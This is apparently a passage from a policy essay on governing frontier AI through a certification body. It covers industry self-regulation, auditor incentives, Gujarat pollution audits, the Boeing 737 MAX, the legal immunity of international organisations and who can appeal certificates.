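The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, can change the rules itself, inspects FINRA's work, and can remove its officers for misconduct. It also reviews FINRA's disciplinary decisions, and a broker can then appeal to a federal court. In November 2024 an appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The industry pays for FINRA and does much of the work, but the government can overrule it at almost every step,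 so "self-regulation" is a misleading name for the arrangement.

Even with all this supervision, FINRA has critics. Kahn cites Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint that it favours the firms that pay for it over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, considers its fines too low and says some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. SLCG, a consultancy, found that FINRA labelled no firms "restricted" in the first year it could, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG may gain from criticising FINRA because it advises law firms on securities disputes, but it is still striking that FINRA restricted no firms in a whole year.

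The comparison with AI fails in several ways. The SEC knows enough about securities to second-guess FINRA, whereas no federal agency has a comparable record of judging frontier models. Kahn notes that the SEC is also the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to bodies like FINRA and oversee them. That may be why the White House, according to Bloomberg, considered putting the AI body under the SEC. Under that arrangement, officials who specialise in stock markets would have to decide matters such as whether a biological test was too easy.

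FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can survive losing one. If three laboratories each paid a third of an AI body's budget, any one could cause a crisis by leaving. A cheated investor, unlike a patient in C, knows whom to complain about and can produce account statements.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The White House version of the plan stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* summarises reporting that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. The three had been discussing a standards body before Amodei called for coordination in September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*.

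The new body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for outside testing before release and for incident reporting, work out how laboratories should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. In late September the working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself. Some members thought the government's testing centre lacked the resources and wanted to supplement its tests, but nobody had settled how the Authority and the centre would divide the work.

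Accrediting auditors may be the organisation's most important function, although testing attracts more attention. If the three companies control the organisation, each could let an outside auditor test its models and still have influenced who was eligible to do it. A strict auditor might lose its accreditation and, with it, the business of all three companies.

The list of possible leaders shows how small the field is. It included Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser, and Arati Prabhakar, a former Biden adviser. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's testing centre. Nobody had yet approached some people on the list. Barnes and Christiano have the knowledge the Authority would need, but both would have conflicts of interest.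 METR might want accreditation from an Authority that its head advised, and Christiano would have duties to a laboratory's foundation and to a government agency. Both would have to recuse themselves from some decisions.

Membership was also undecided. The working group expected Meta and many open-source developers to fall outside the first round of evaluations, though the standards could apply to their models later if they became capable enough. The founders would write the benchmarks used to determine this, so they could set a threshold that covered a rival's next model or left a dangerous open model untested.

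The Authority was still only a plan in late September 2026, although reports about it can give the impression that it already exists. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the intended launch date as the end of 2026 or early 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) still described it as a plan on 28 September and noted that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

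The Authority had apparently not launched by early December. OpenAI was still asking for common standards on 30 November. Two days later, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reproduces an Axios article, reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the 11 weeks since Amodei's appeal. This evidence is not conclusive, because the companies could have registered an organisation quietly, but an Authority that nobody had heard from would not yet be setting standards.

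| | Hassabis's standards body | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source members | Undecided in September 2026 | More governors from outside the industry than inside |
| Funding | Frontier laboratories | Presumably the member companies | Member firms |
| Testing | Tests models, with federal agencies where national security is involved | Sets standards, and might also test | Inspects firms and their conduct |
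| Membership | Frontier developers, voluntary at first | Undecided | Compulsory for most brokers who serve the public |
| Government oversight | Expected, by the SEC in the White House version | None planned | SEC |
| Status in early December 2026 | Proposal | Plan | Operating since 2007 |

### Two meanings of capture

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, fears a different kind of capture. Kahn reports that Sacks saw merit in Hassabis's idea in July. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article hostile to Anthropic, reports that by August he was calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He argued that the term "self-regulation" disguised a new government regulator, and later that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's legislative proposals while makers of small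 custom models could not.

The arithmetic supports his point, since a $5 million test would be trivial for a company with $40 billion in revenue and ruinous for one with $10 million. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier addresses much of this objection, provided that someone other than the leading laboratories decides where the frontier begins. But an exempt small company can still download a powerful open model and remove its safeguards.

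Critics of FINRA worry that a regulator will be too lenient with its members, while Sacks worries that it will be too hard on everyone else. The body could do both at once, for example by marking its funders' borderline answers generously and making newcomers wait six months for a test. The large laboratories would benefit from both practices.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to a different arrangement, in which outside evaluators such as METR would have continuing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

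Placing evaluators inside a laboratory for months could fix the problem of a two-day test, because they might know that an earlier version had failed or that the engineers doubted their own safeguards. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, with freedom to publish subject to limited restrictions for confidentiality and security. Publication matters because the company otherwise chooses what its safety reports "include and omit", as Amodei admits in a quotation in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

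Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal powers, and a bank cannot make them leave, whereas Anthropic made its commitment unilaterally and could end it the same way. In terms of Bovens's definition of accountability, the evaluators can obtain information and ask for explanations, but someone else, such as a regulator who read their findings, would have to impose any consequences.

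Working inside a company also affects people's judgement. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor reviewing the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision at its request, found its staff too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Those staff were public officials with statutory powers. Evaluators who work alongside a company's engineers and need its goodwill to renew their contract would find it even harder to challenge the company. Moving them to another laboratory every year or two would help, although they would have to learn each new company's systems.

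Amodei now wants Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory. He also wants government agencies or licensed independent organisations to test models, and a regulator that can ban a release, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). If Congress agreed, that would remove the main weakness of his company's promise.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to pay assessors comes from pollution audits of factories in India. In Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to choose and pay private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

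They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system, while the others went on choosing and paying their auditors. The reform combined several changes. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent institutions revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings had been accurate.

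Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, but the independent measurements put the figure at 59%. The auditors' false readings clustered just below the limit, where a plant could pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings wrongly showed a plant to be within the limit. The reform cut these errors by about 80%, which implies a rate of roughly 6%.

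Some auditors worked in both groups during the same period, and they reported more honestly at the plants in the reformed group. The difference therefore came from who paid them and who might check their work, not from better auditors or better instruments.

Emissions from plants in the reformed group also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. This result matters more to patients in C, who gain nothing from an honest report if the laboratory doesn't change the model.

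The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, because the reform introduced central payment and repeat measurements at the same time. The repeat measurements may account for much of the improvement, and they are the hardest part to copy for AI. An engineer can put a second probe into a chimney and get a number, but two specialists may honestly disagree about whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon. Gujarat also already had a regulator that could close plants and a law that obliged them to admit an auditor. The reform might have achieved much less if plants could have refused entry.

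AI companies were meanwhile adopting something close to the old Gujarat system. On 3 December 2026 the White House met the six companies that had signed a voluntary accord in September. The companies pledged to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), which quotes the White House statement. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the Gujarat results are a good reason to read the first audit reports sceptically. A reassuring report might still be true, but readers could not tell until someone else repeated part of the work.

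### The Boeing 737 MAX

In Gujarat, the plants paid outside auditors. The FAA goes further and lets Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on Boeing's aircraft. These employees act for the FAA, but Boeing pays their salaries and manages their careers.

An Indonesian airline's 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian airline's crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The passengers had depended on a certificate that the United States issued and their own countries accepted, much as patients in C would depend on the AI body's certificate.

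The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it, partly because Boeing had not kept the FAA fully informed as the design changed. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated authority. The team also saw signs that Boeing put undue pressure on some of those employees.

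Staff of the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee gave more examples in their September 2020 final report. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds if MCAS activated unexpectedly, but in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees in this role who replied said they had experienced undue pressure. The committee's staff also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

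Official inquiries disagreed about delegation. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and that the FAA should keep it. Aviation had become very safe while regulators delegated work to manufacturers, and the FAA could not have hired enough engineers to do all the work itself. Congress also kept delegation, but a law it passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf and penalizes managers who interfere with them.

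The more useful lesson for AI is that a regulator must know enough to ask for the right results. The FAA could have asked for the simulator result if it had understood how much depended on the pilot's reaction time. A certifier that let laboratories run most of the tests would therefore need enough specialists of its own to repeat the important ones. Laboratory employees who run tests should also have a protected way to report bad results directly to the certifier.

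### Safeguards

A levy would make a laboratory's payments to the body independent of the body's verdicts. If the body charges for each test, a laboratory can withhold its business from a strict assessor. Under a levy, every frontier developer selling in the member states would pay a share set by a fixed formula, perhaps based on its AI revenue there, whether its models passed, failed or were never tested. Governments would have to collect the money by law and set the budget for several years at a time, or the laboratories would lobby to cut it after an unwelcome decision.

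Random assignment removes the reward for leniency. If the body randomly picks one of five accredited assessors for each model, an assessor has a one-in-five chance of judging a laboratory's next model, whether it passes or fails the current one. This works less well when only two or three teams can run a biological test, because each will see the same laboratory again soon. The body should also forbid assessors from selling the laboratories other services, since a consulting contract could make them dependent on the laboratories again.

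The body could copy Gujarat's repeat measurements by having a second team re-mark a random fifth of the transcripts without knowing the original marks. In a test with 40 tasks, that would be only eight transcripts, so the second team should also re-mark all the borderline ones. Comparing the two teams' marks over many tests would reveal persistent leniency, even if the teams disagreed honestly about particular answers.

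An independent majority on the board helps, but less than it seems to. On a board of 11 with six independent members, the other five need to persuade only one of the six to win a vote. The laboratories could also influence who counts as independent. Governments, universities and groups like the hospital association should therefore nominate the six. Members with ties to a laboratory should not vote on any laboratory's certificate, because they would benefit from failing a competitor as well as from passing their own.

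Limits on moving between jobs should be stricter for people leaving the body than for those joining it. Someone who has left a laboratory and sold her shares brings knowledge and has fairly little left to gain from pleasing it. She could assess only other companies' models at first. An assessor who hopes to join a laboratory has more to gain from pleasing it, so the body could make assessors wait, say, two years before working for any company they had judged. It would have to pay them well to accept this, or the people with the best prospects would not apply.

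All of these depend on the body having access to the model. The EU's AI Act already gives the Commission a right of access. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would make independent evaluation a legal duty for frontier companies operating there, with significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes, however, that the government had not yet published a draft law. Such laws work best in large markets, because a laboratory might leave a small country rather than let its officials examine the model.

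B's law could make access a condition of sale, but it could not override an order from A's government like the one that cut off the British institute, so A would have to promise in the treaty not to block assessors. The body also needs access after issuing the certificate, to check the repaired safeguards and any new version, but by then the laboratory already has what it wanted. The certificate should therefore lapse if access stops. A laboratory that stopped cooperating would then lose B's market without anyone first having to prove that its model is dangerous.

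## Appeals, courts and legal immunity

If a body founded by treaty withdrew a laboratory's certificate and the laboratory sued, most judges would dismiss the case without considering whether the assessors had made a mistake. International organisations usually have immunity, which means that nobody can sue one in a national court without its consent.

### Immunity and the right to a court

Suppose a certification body has offices in countries A and B. Without immunity, a court in A could order it to certify a laboratory's model and a court in B could order it not to. Immunity stops any one country from using its courts to control an organisation that belongs to all its members. But it also denies people with good claims the chance to prove them.

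The European Court of Human Rights' *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999) is the leading European case on when an international organisation's immunity restricts access to a court too much. Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, two British programmers, had worked since 1977 at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, through outside companies. When their contracts ended in 1990, they told a German labour court that the law on temporary workers had made them employees of the agency. The agency claimed immunity, and German courts at three levels accepted this. The agency's convention obliges its governing council to waive immunity if relying on it would impede justice and a waiver would not harm the agency, but the council refused. The two men complained to the European Court that Germany had denied them access to a court.

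The judges in Strasbourg said that a state may limit access to its courts if the limit has a legitimate aim, is proportionate to that aim and leaves the essence of the right intact. They accepted that protecting the agency from interference by individual governments was a legitimate aim. For proportionality, "a material factor" was whether the men had reasonable alternative ways to protect their rights. The agency had an independent Appeals Board that could cancel its decisions and order compensation. The two men may not have counted as staff who could use the Board, which was doubtful, but the judges said the Board should have had the chance to decide that. The men could also have claimed damages from the companies that hired them out. The Court unanimously found no violation, although the European Commission of Human Rights, which examined the case first, had split 17 to 15.

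The lack of an alternative does not automatically defeat immunity, so the test is weaker than it sounds. Relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica in 1995 sued the UN in the Netherlands because its peacekeepers had failed to protect the town. They had no other way to bring a claim against the UN, but in 2013 the European Court of Human Rights still accepted the UN's immunity. The Court has found no violation in any of the about nine cases it has decided on this subject.

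Some national judges have been stricter. In 2003 a Belgian court refused to recognise the immunity of the Western European Union, a defence organisation, against a former employee called Siedler. The court thought the organisation's internal appeals commission was too dependent on the member governments, which appointed the commission's members for only two years at a time. An AI body with a similarly weak appeals panel might have to defend itself in a Belgian court, so its founders have a self-interested reason to set up a stronger panel.

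### Jam v. International Finance Corporation

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, lent $450 million in 2008 towards a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishermen said the plant had polluted their air, land and water. The IFC's own auditors found that the plant's owner had not followed its environmental plan, and criticised the IFC's supervision. The audit did not settle the local people's claim for damages, so they sued the IFC in Washington in 2015.

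A 1945 U.S. law gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments. At the time, foreign governments were immune from almost every claim, but people can now sue them over some commercial activities. In February 2019 the U.S. Supreme Court held, by seven votes to one, that international organisations have only this narrower immunity.

This helped future claimants less than it seemed to. The Court pointed out that an organisation's charter can set a different level of immunity, and that many do. Where the charter does not, the claim must concern commercial activity with a sufficient link to the United States. The fishermen could not show that link, and in July 2021 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2021), upheld a ruling that the IFC was immune even under the new standard. Jones Day's *DC Circuit Holds International Finance Corporation Immune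 from Suit* (2021) explains that the judges placed the core of the claim in India, where the pollution happened, so sending money from Washington was not enough to establish the link.

The fishermen asked the Supreme Court to hear the case again. According to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, one of their questions was whether an organisation waives its immunity if its treaty says that people may sue it. In April 2022, the Court declined to hear the case. After seven years, no judge had decided whether the IFC had been negligent.

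Suppose the AI body had its headquarters in New York, its assessors marked a test carelessly there, and criminals then used the model against a hospital in C. An American judge who followed *Jam* would probably place the core of the claim in C. The laboratory would have a better argument if it sued over a refused certificate, because the body made that decision in New York, but it would also have to show that certification is a commercial activity. American courts ask whether a private company could do the same kind of thing. Private companies often certify products, but only governments can close a market. The founders could avoid the argument by writing full immunity into the treaty, which most governments would probably prefer.

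A private body, such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would have no treaty immunity. It might still get some protection, since American courts do not allow damages claims against FINRA, a private body that regulates brokers, over its regulatory work.

### Kadi and the review of national measures

Because courts can rarely judge an international organisation, people have looked for someone else to sue or somewhere else to complain. The table lists four routes they have used.

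| Route | Who may complain | What the reviewer examines | What the reviewer can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU courts, on UN sanctions | A person whom the EU's own measure names | Whether the procedure was fair and the evidence supports the listing | Annulment of the EU measure, but not of the UN listing |
| UN sanctions Ombudsperson | People and organisations on the list for ISIL (Islamic State) and al-Qaida | Whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today | A recommendation to delist, which is hard to reject |
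| World Bank Inspection Panel | Two or more people whom a Bank project may harm | Whether the Bank followed its own policies | Nothing, but it reports to the Bank's directors |
| EU Court of Justice, on harmonised standards | A party to a national case, if the judge refers a question | What the standard means | An interpretation that binds the national judge |

In October 2001 a UN sanctions committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it linked to al-Qaida. The EU froze his money under a regulation that copied the list. Kadi could not sue the UN, so he challenged the regulation. In September 2008 the EU Court of Justice annulled it as far as it concerned him, because the EU had neither disclosed the evidence against him nor let him answer it. The Court gave the EU three months to correct this. The European Commission sent Kadi a summary of the UN's reasons, considered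 his reply and kept his money frozen.

Kadi sued again. In July 2013 the Court ruled that judges must check that evidence supports at least one reason strong enough to justify the listing, and that none of the reasons in his case met that test. This was his second win in court, but the UN had already delisted him in October 2012, after his assets had been frozen for 11 years.

The laboratory could challenge B's refusal to admit its model in the same way. B's courts would not need jurisdiction over the body, because the defendant would be B's ministry. But winning would help the laboratory less than it helped Kadi. When a court annuls an asset freeze, the owner can spend the money, whereas annulling the refusal would leave in place B's law banning every model without a certificate. The laboratory would also need the court to order the ministry to decide again without treating the body's verdict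 as final.

### The UN Ombudsperson

The Security Council created the office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009, partly because of the first *Kadi* judgment. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, talks to the person who wants to leave the list, and sends a report to the sanctions committee. Since 2011, a recommendation to delist has taken effect after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to reject it or one of them has the matter referred to the Security Council. In the office's first ten years, nobody overrode such a recommendation.

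By 26 September 2024 the Ombudsperson had accepted 111 petitions, according to the United Nations (2024). Of the 102 that had completed the process, 71 had succeeded and 31 had failed. A 70% success rate is high for any kind of appeal, but some of the 71 listings may have been justified when they were made. The Ombudsperson asks whether there are grounds for the listing now, so someone who supported al-Qaida in 2001 and later left it can succeed. People with hopeless cases may also not apply, which would raise the success rate.

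The office is fragile. It was vacant for most of a year in 2017–18, and the next Ombudsperson, Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, left in 2021 after repeatedly warning that it lacked institutional independence. The United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024) gives the current Ombudsperson, Richard Malanjum, a term ending on 13 February 2027, the longest the rules allow. The office's mandate expires four months later unless the Security Council renews it, which could make it hard to recruit a good successor.

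The Ombudsperson also deals only with the ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida sanctions list. Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*, which reproduces UN announcements, reports a removal in June 2025 after the Ombudsperson's review. In October 2026 the UN removed an entry from its list of people and organisations connected with Saddam Hussein's government, but nobody on that list can apply to the Ombudsperson.

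The voting rule is the part most worth copying. If the AI body's members could reject a reviewer's recommendation only unanimously, A's vote alone could protect its laboratory from a refusal that the reviewer thought mistaken. The rule could also help people in C, because A and B could not save a certificate that the reviewer recommended withdrawing if any other member sided with the reviewer.

### The World Bank Inspection Panel

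The World Bank set up its Inspection Panel in 1993. The Panel's reports are not binding, but they can embarrass the Bank into acting. The first complaint concerned the Arun III dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew its support in 1995.

A later case shows the limits of this. China wanted the Bank to help pay for moving about 58,000 poor farmers to an area where Tibetans and Mongols lived. The Washington-based International Campaign for Tibet complained on behalf of local people, and the Bank's directors ordered an investigation. The Panel found serious breaches of the Bank's policies. In 2000 China withdrew its request and said it would carry out the plan itself. The Bank had corrected its conduct, but the people living there lost whatever protection its rules had given them.

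The Panel asks only whether the Bank followed its own policies. Suppose the hospital association complained to a similar panel that a certified model could break into the old software in C's hospitals. If the AI standard required tests only against modern software, the assessors would have broken no rule. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people subject to AI systems need accessible challenges, impartial review and remedies that correct the rules as well as individual outcomes. The association would need a remedy that corrects the standard, because withdrawing one certificate would not stop the body from certifying the next model under the same standard.

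### James Elliott and harmonised standards

In *James Elliott*, an Irish builder sued the company that had supplied crushed stone for a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which made it swell and crack the building. Part of the dispute depended on a harmonised standard. In October 2016 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the standard formed part of EU law, so the court could interpret it.

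After establishing its jurisdiction, the Court said the standard did not dictate how an Irish judge should decide whether the supplier had broken the contract. The Court did not settle whether it could strike down a harmonised standard. The ruling is useful to a laboratory mainly when an ambiguous phrase in a standard keeps its model out of the EU. If "usable help" could mean either a complete recipe or a useful hint, a national judge could ask the Court which meaning applied.

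A case from 2022 is closer to the position of people in C. Dutch anti-smoking campaigners and the city of Amsterdam objected to the ISO method that EU law requires for measuring tar and nicotine in cigarettes. Cigarette filters have tiny holes that let in air during the machine test, but smokers partly cover these holes with their fingers and lips. The EU Court of Justice upheld the law but added that ISO standards could not bind the general public unless the EU had published them in its official journal. The campaigners were able to bring the case because a Dutch regulator had refused to take the cigarettes off the market, which gave them a national decision to challenge. The hospital association has no such decision in C, where the laboratory does not sell its model.

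### Arguing about evidence the claimant cannot see

Courts have three main ways of reviewing a decision based on secret evidence. They can give the claimant a summary of the evidence, let a security-cleared lawyer read it on the claimant's behalf, or hear part of the case in closed session. They often combine these methods.

A summary must be specific enough for the laboratory to answer it. "The model failed the biological test" gives the laboratory nothing specific to dispute. A more useful summary would say that the model, with its safeguards on, gave usable help on three of 40 tasks when the limit was two. If the body also shows the laboratory those three answers, the laboratory's engineers can argue that one of them was too vague to help anyone. The body can still withhold the marking guide and the unused questions.

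Britain has used security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, in immigration and terrorism cases since 1997. The advocate argues for the claimant but, after reading the secret material, normally needs permission to discuss the case with them. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the system in 2009 on condition that claimants know enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. In an AI case the advocate would also need a security-cleared biologist, since a lawyer cannot tell whether a model's answer would help somebody make a biological weapon. Few such biologists exist, and some will have worked for the certifying or regulating body or the AI laboratory.

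In a closed hearing, the judges can question the assessors about the secret material. They then usually write a public judgment and a closed one. This is reasonable in a single case, but over time the closed judgments may establish rules that only the body's lawyers know. The tribunal should publish any general rule it adopts, even if it has to leave out the facts of the case.

In the second *Kadi* case, the EU Court said that when a government will not show its intelligence even to the judges, they must decide on the material they do have. An AI tribunal should do the same. If B's intelligence service claimed that terrorists were using the laboratory's model but refused to show anyone its evidence, the tribunal should ignore the claim.

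All these methods assume that the secret evidence counts against the claimant. The hospital association would instead want to see the evidence that persuaded the assessors to pass the model. Nobody has accused the association of anything, so a court might see nothing unfair in keeping that evidence from it. The body's rules would have to expressly give the association an advocate.

### What a reviewer without AI expertise can check

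A panel of lawyers and retired judges could not grade the biological test, but it could find many of the important mistakes. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes how American courts review agencies that know far more about their subjects than judges do. The courts check whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons, and they reject reasons invented afterwards. Lawyers call a demanding version of this "hard look" review.

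One case Caputo cites, from 1983, concerned an agency that had abandoned a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency reasoned that owners would detach the automatic belts. The Supreme Court's judges were not car engineers, but they could see that this did not justify dropping the airbag requirement too, and that the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

The AI panel could start by checking whether the body had acted within its powers. If the treaty covered only hacking and biological weapons, the body could not refuse a certificate because the model gave bad financial advice. The panel could also easily check procedure, using dates and file records to establish whether the assessors tested the right version and whether the laboratory saw the draft findings in time to answer them. It could ask whether an assessor had owned shares in a competitor or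 applied for a job there.

Checking whether the body treated similar models consistently takes more work but may be the most revealing check. If the body had passed a rival's model that gave three dangerous answers and failed this one, which also gave three, the assessors would have to explain the difference. They might have a good explanation, for example that the rival's answers concerned an earlier and less dangerous stage. The panel would then need an independent biologist to judge whether this was plausible, but the biologist would not have to repeat the whole test.

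Most faults in an evaluation can be corrected without repeating it. If the assessors forgot to give reasons, they can add them later, although the panel should compare them with notes made at the time. If someone with a conflict of interest marked the answers, another specialist can re-mark the transcripts. A new test is necessary when the record is useless, as when the assessors tested the wrong version, left the safeguards off by mistake or used questions that had leaked. It may also be necessary if someone finds a danger that the old tasks did not cover.

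Laboratories will sometimes want another test simply because they think they were unlucky, and they may be right. Suppose a model may give at most two dangerous answers in 40 tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of what criminals might ask. If p is the model's true rate of dangerous answers, its chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(40, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0, 1 and 2.

A model whose true rate of dangerous answers is 4%, below the 5% limit, fails the test 21% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 10% passes 22% of the time. If a laboratory could demand one more test after failing and had to pass only once, the worse model's chance of passing would rise to 40%. The body can avoid most of this increase by adding the two results together and allowing four dangerous answers in 80. The better model's chance of failing then falls to 13%, and the worse model's chance of passing rises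 only to 24%. An appeals panel should therefore be reluctant to order a new test that discards the old result, unless it has found a fault in the old test.

### The laboratory refused a certificate

The laboratory has the best prospects of the three claimants in the invented case, because the decision names it. It should normally begin with the body's own appeals panel, which can send the certificate back for a new decision. If the panel is independent, B's judges will probably leave the matter to it, as the judges did in *Waite and Kennedy*. If the panel is a committee of government delegates that gives no reasons, the laboratory can raise this in B's courts, where *Kadi* and the Belgian case would support its argument.

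Its main enemy is delay, so time limits and interim measures matter more to it than the finer points of immunity.

### Country A judged non-compliant

Under jurisdictional certification, the body might decide that a state regulates its laboratories badly. A national court would be of little use to that state, and its natural remedy would be arbitration under the treaty. The European Space Agency's convention, for example, lets a member state take a dispute with the agency to an international tribunal. Alternatively, the treaty could follow the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which lets states bring certain disputes with each other before ICAO's Council, made up of government representatives, and appeal to the International Court of Justice.

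A's case would involve fewer secrets than the laboratory's, and A could make a good argument from consistency. If the body failed A for lacking stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents, A could probably point to several certified countries that also lacked them, since the World Internet Conference's study found such arrangements in only a minority of countries.

The laboratory would not control A's appeal. A could drop the case in exchange for a seat on the board, leaving the laboratory shut out of B.

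### People in C who object to a certificate

Patients in C are in a far worse position. C's government never joined the treaty, so it cannot use the arbitration procedure. C's courts might hear a claim, since C never promised to respect the body's immunity. But the body would have no office or money in C, and a court elsewhere would be unlikely to enforce the judgment.

In B's courts, the patients would have to show standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the decision. EU law is particularly strict. People who want the EU courts to annul a measure addressed to someone else must normally show that it affects them in a way that distinguishes them from everybody else. In 2021 the Court of Justice applied this rule to reject a case brought by families from several EU countries, Kenya and Fiji, who argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak. The court reasoned that climate change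 affects everyone, even if it affects people differently. On this reasoning, a person threatened by a dangerous model is less likely to have standing if the model threatens many other people too.

Timing is another obstacle. Before an attack, a patient in C can show only a small risk of harm, which may not persuade a judge. After an attack, an injured patient must prove that the model made the attack possible. The laboratory would present the certificate as evidence that it had been careful. If the patient sued the body instead, it would claim immunity.

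UN peacekeepers introduced cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed around 10,000 people. A UN convention requires the organisation to provide a way to settle private claims, but the UN refused to consider the victims' claims. In 2016 an American appeals court held that the UN was immune even if it had violated this requirement.

Victims of bad certificates have had more success suing a private certifier. TÜV Rheinland, a German company, certified the quality system of a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2021 a Paris court found TÜV negligent in a case involving some 2,700 women from several countries. The ruling came more than ten years after the fraud was discovered, and the women had already been injured, but a court could at least judge the certifier. If governments made the AI certifier a treaty organisation to give it legitimacy,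 patients in C might lose the ability to sue, the one remedy they would have had against a company.

### Whether wider standing would paralyse the body

The obvious remedy is to let people in C challenge a certificate before the body's own appeals panel. Critics would reply that almost anyone in the world could claim a frontier model might harm them. The panel could receive thousands of complaints about every model, competitors could covertly file complaints through campaign groups, and hospitals in B might wait years for a useful product.

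Experience with open complaints procedures gives some reason to doubt that wider standing would bring too many complaints. The World Bank's Inspection Panel received fewer than 200 in its first 30 years, although the Bank lends to projects that affect many millions of people. But the Panel has very little power, and a panel that could withdraw a certificate worth billions of dollars would attract more complaints.

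The more serious worry is that competitors will use complaints to delay their rivals. In the United States, anyone can petition the Food and Drug Administration, and makers of branded drugs have often done so to delay cheaper copies. The agency rejected most of these petitions, but considering them took time. In 2007 Congress barred it from delaying a copy's approval because of a petition unless public health required the delay. An AI body could adopt the same rule, so that a complaint would not by itself suspend a certificate.

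It could also require complainants to identify a particular fault in the evaluation that might have changed the result, not just a general fear of AI. The hospital association, for example, could cite the failure to test old software. The panel could then hear one complaint about that fault, however many hospitals shared it, and reject later ones that added nothing new. Rival laboratories would have to complain under their own names. These rules would exclude some people with real grievances, especially those who could not afford an expert, so the body would have to pay for some technical help.

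Narrow standing can also bias assessors toward certification, a problem that is easy to overlook because it causes no delay. If only laboratories can appeal, an assessor with a borderline result knows that refusing a certificate may lead to months of hostile questions, while granting one will lead to none. Even an honest assessor would be tempted to pass the model. If people in C could appeal, the assessor could also get into trouble for granting a certificate carelessly.

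## Emergency decisions and the cost of procedure

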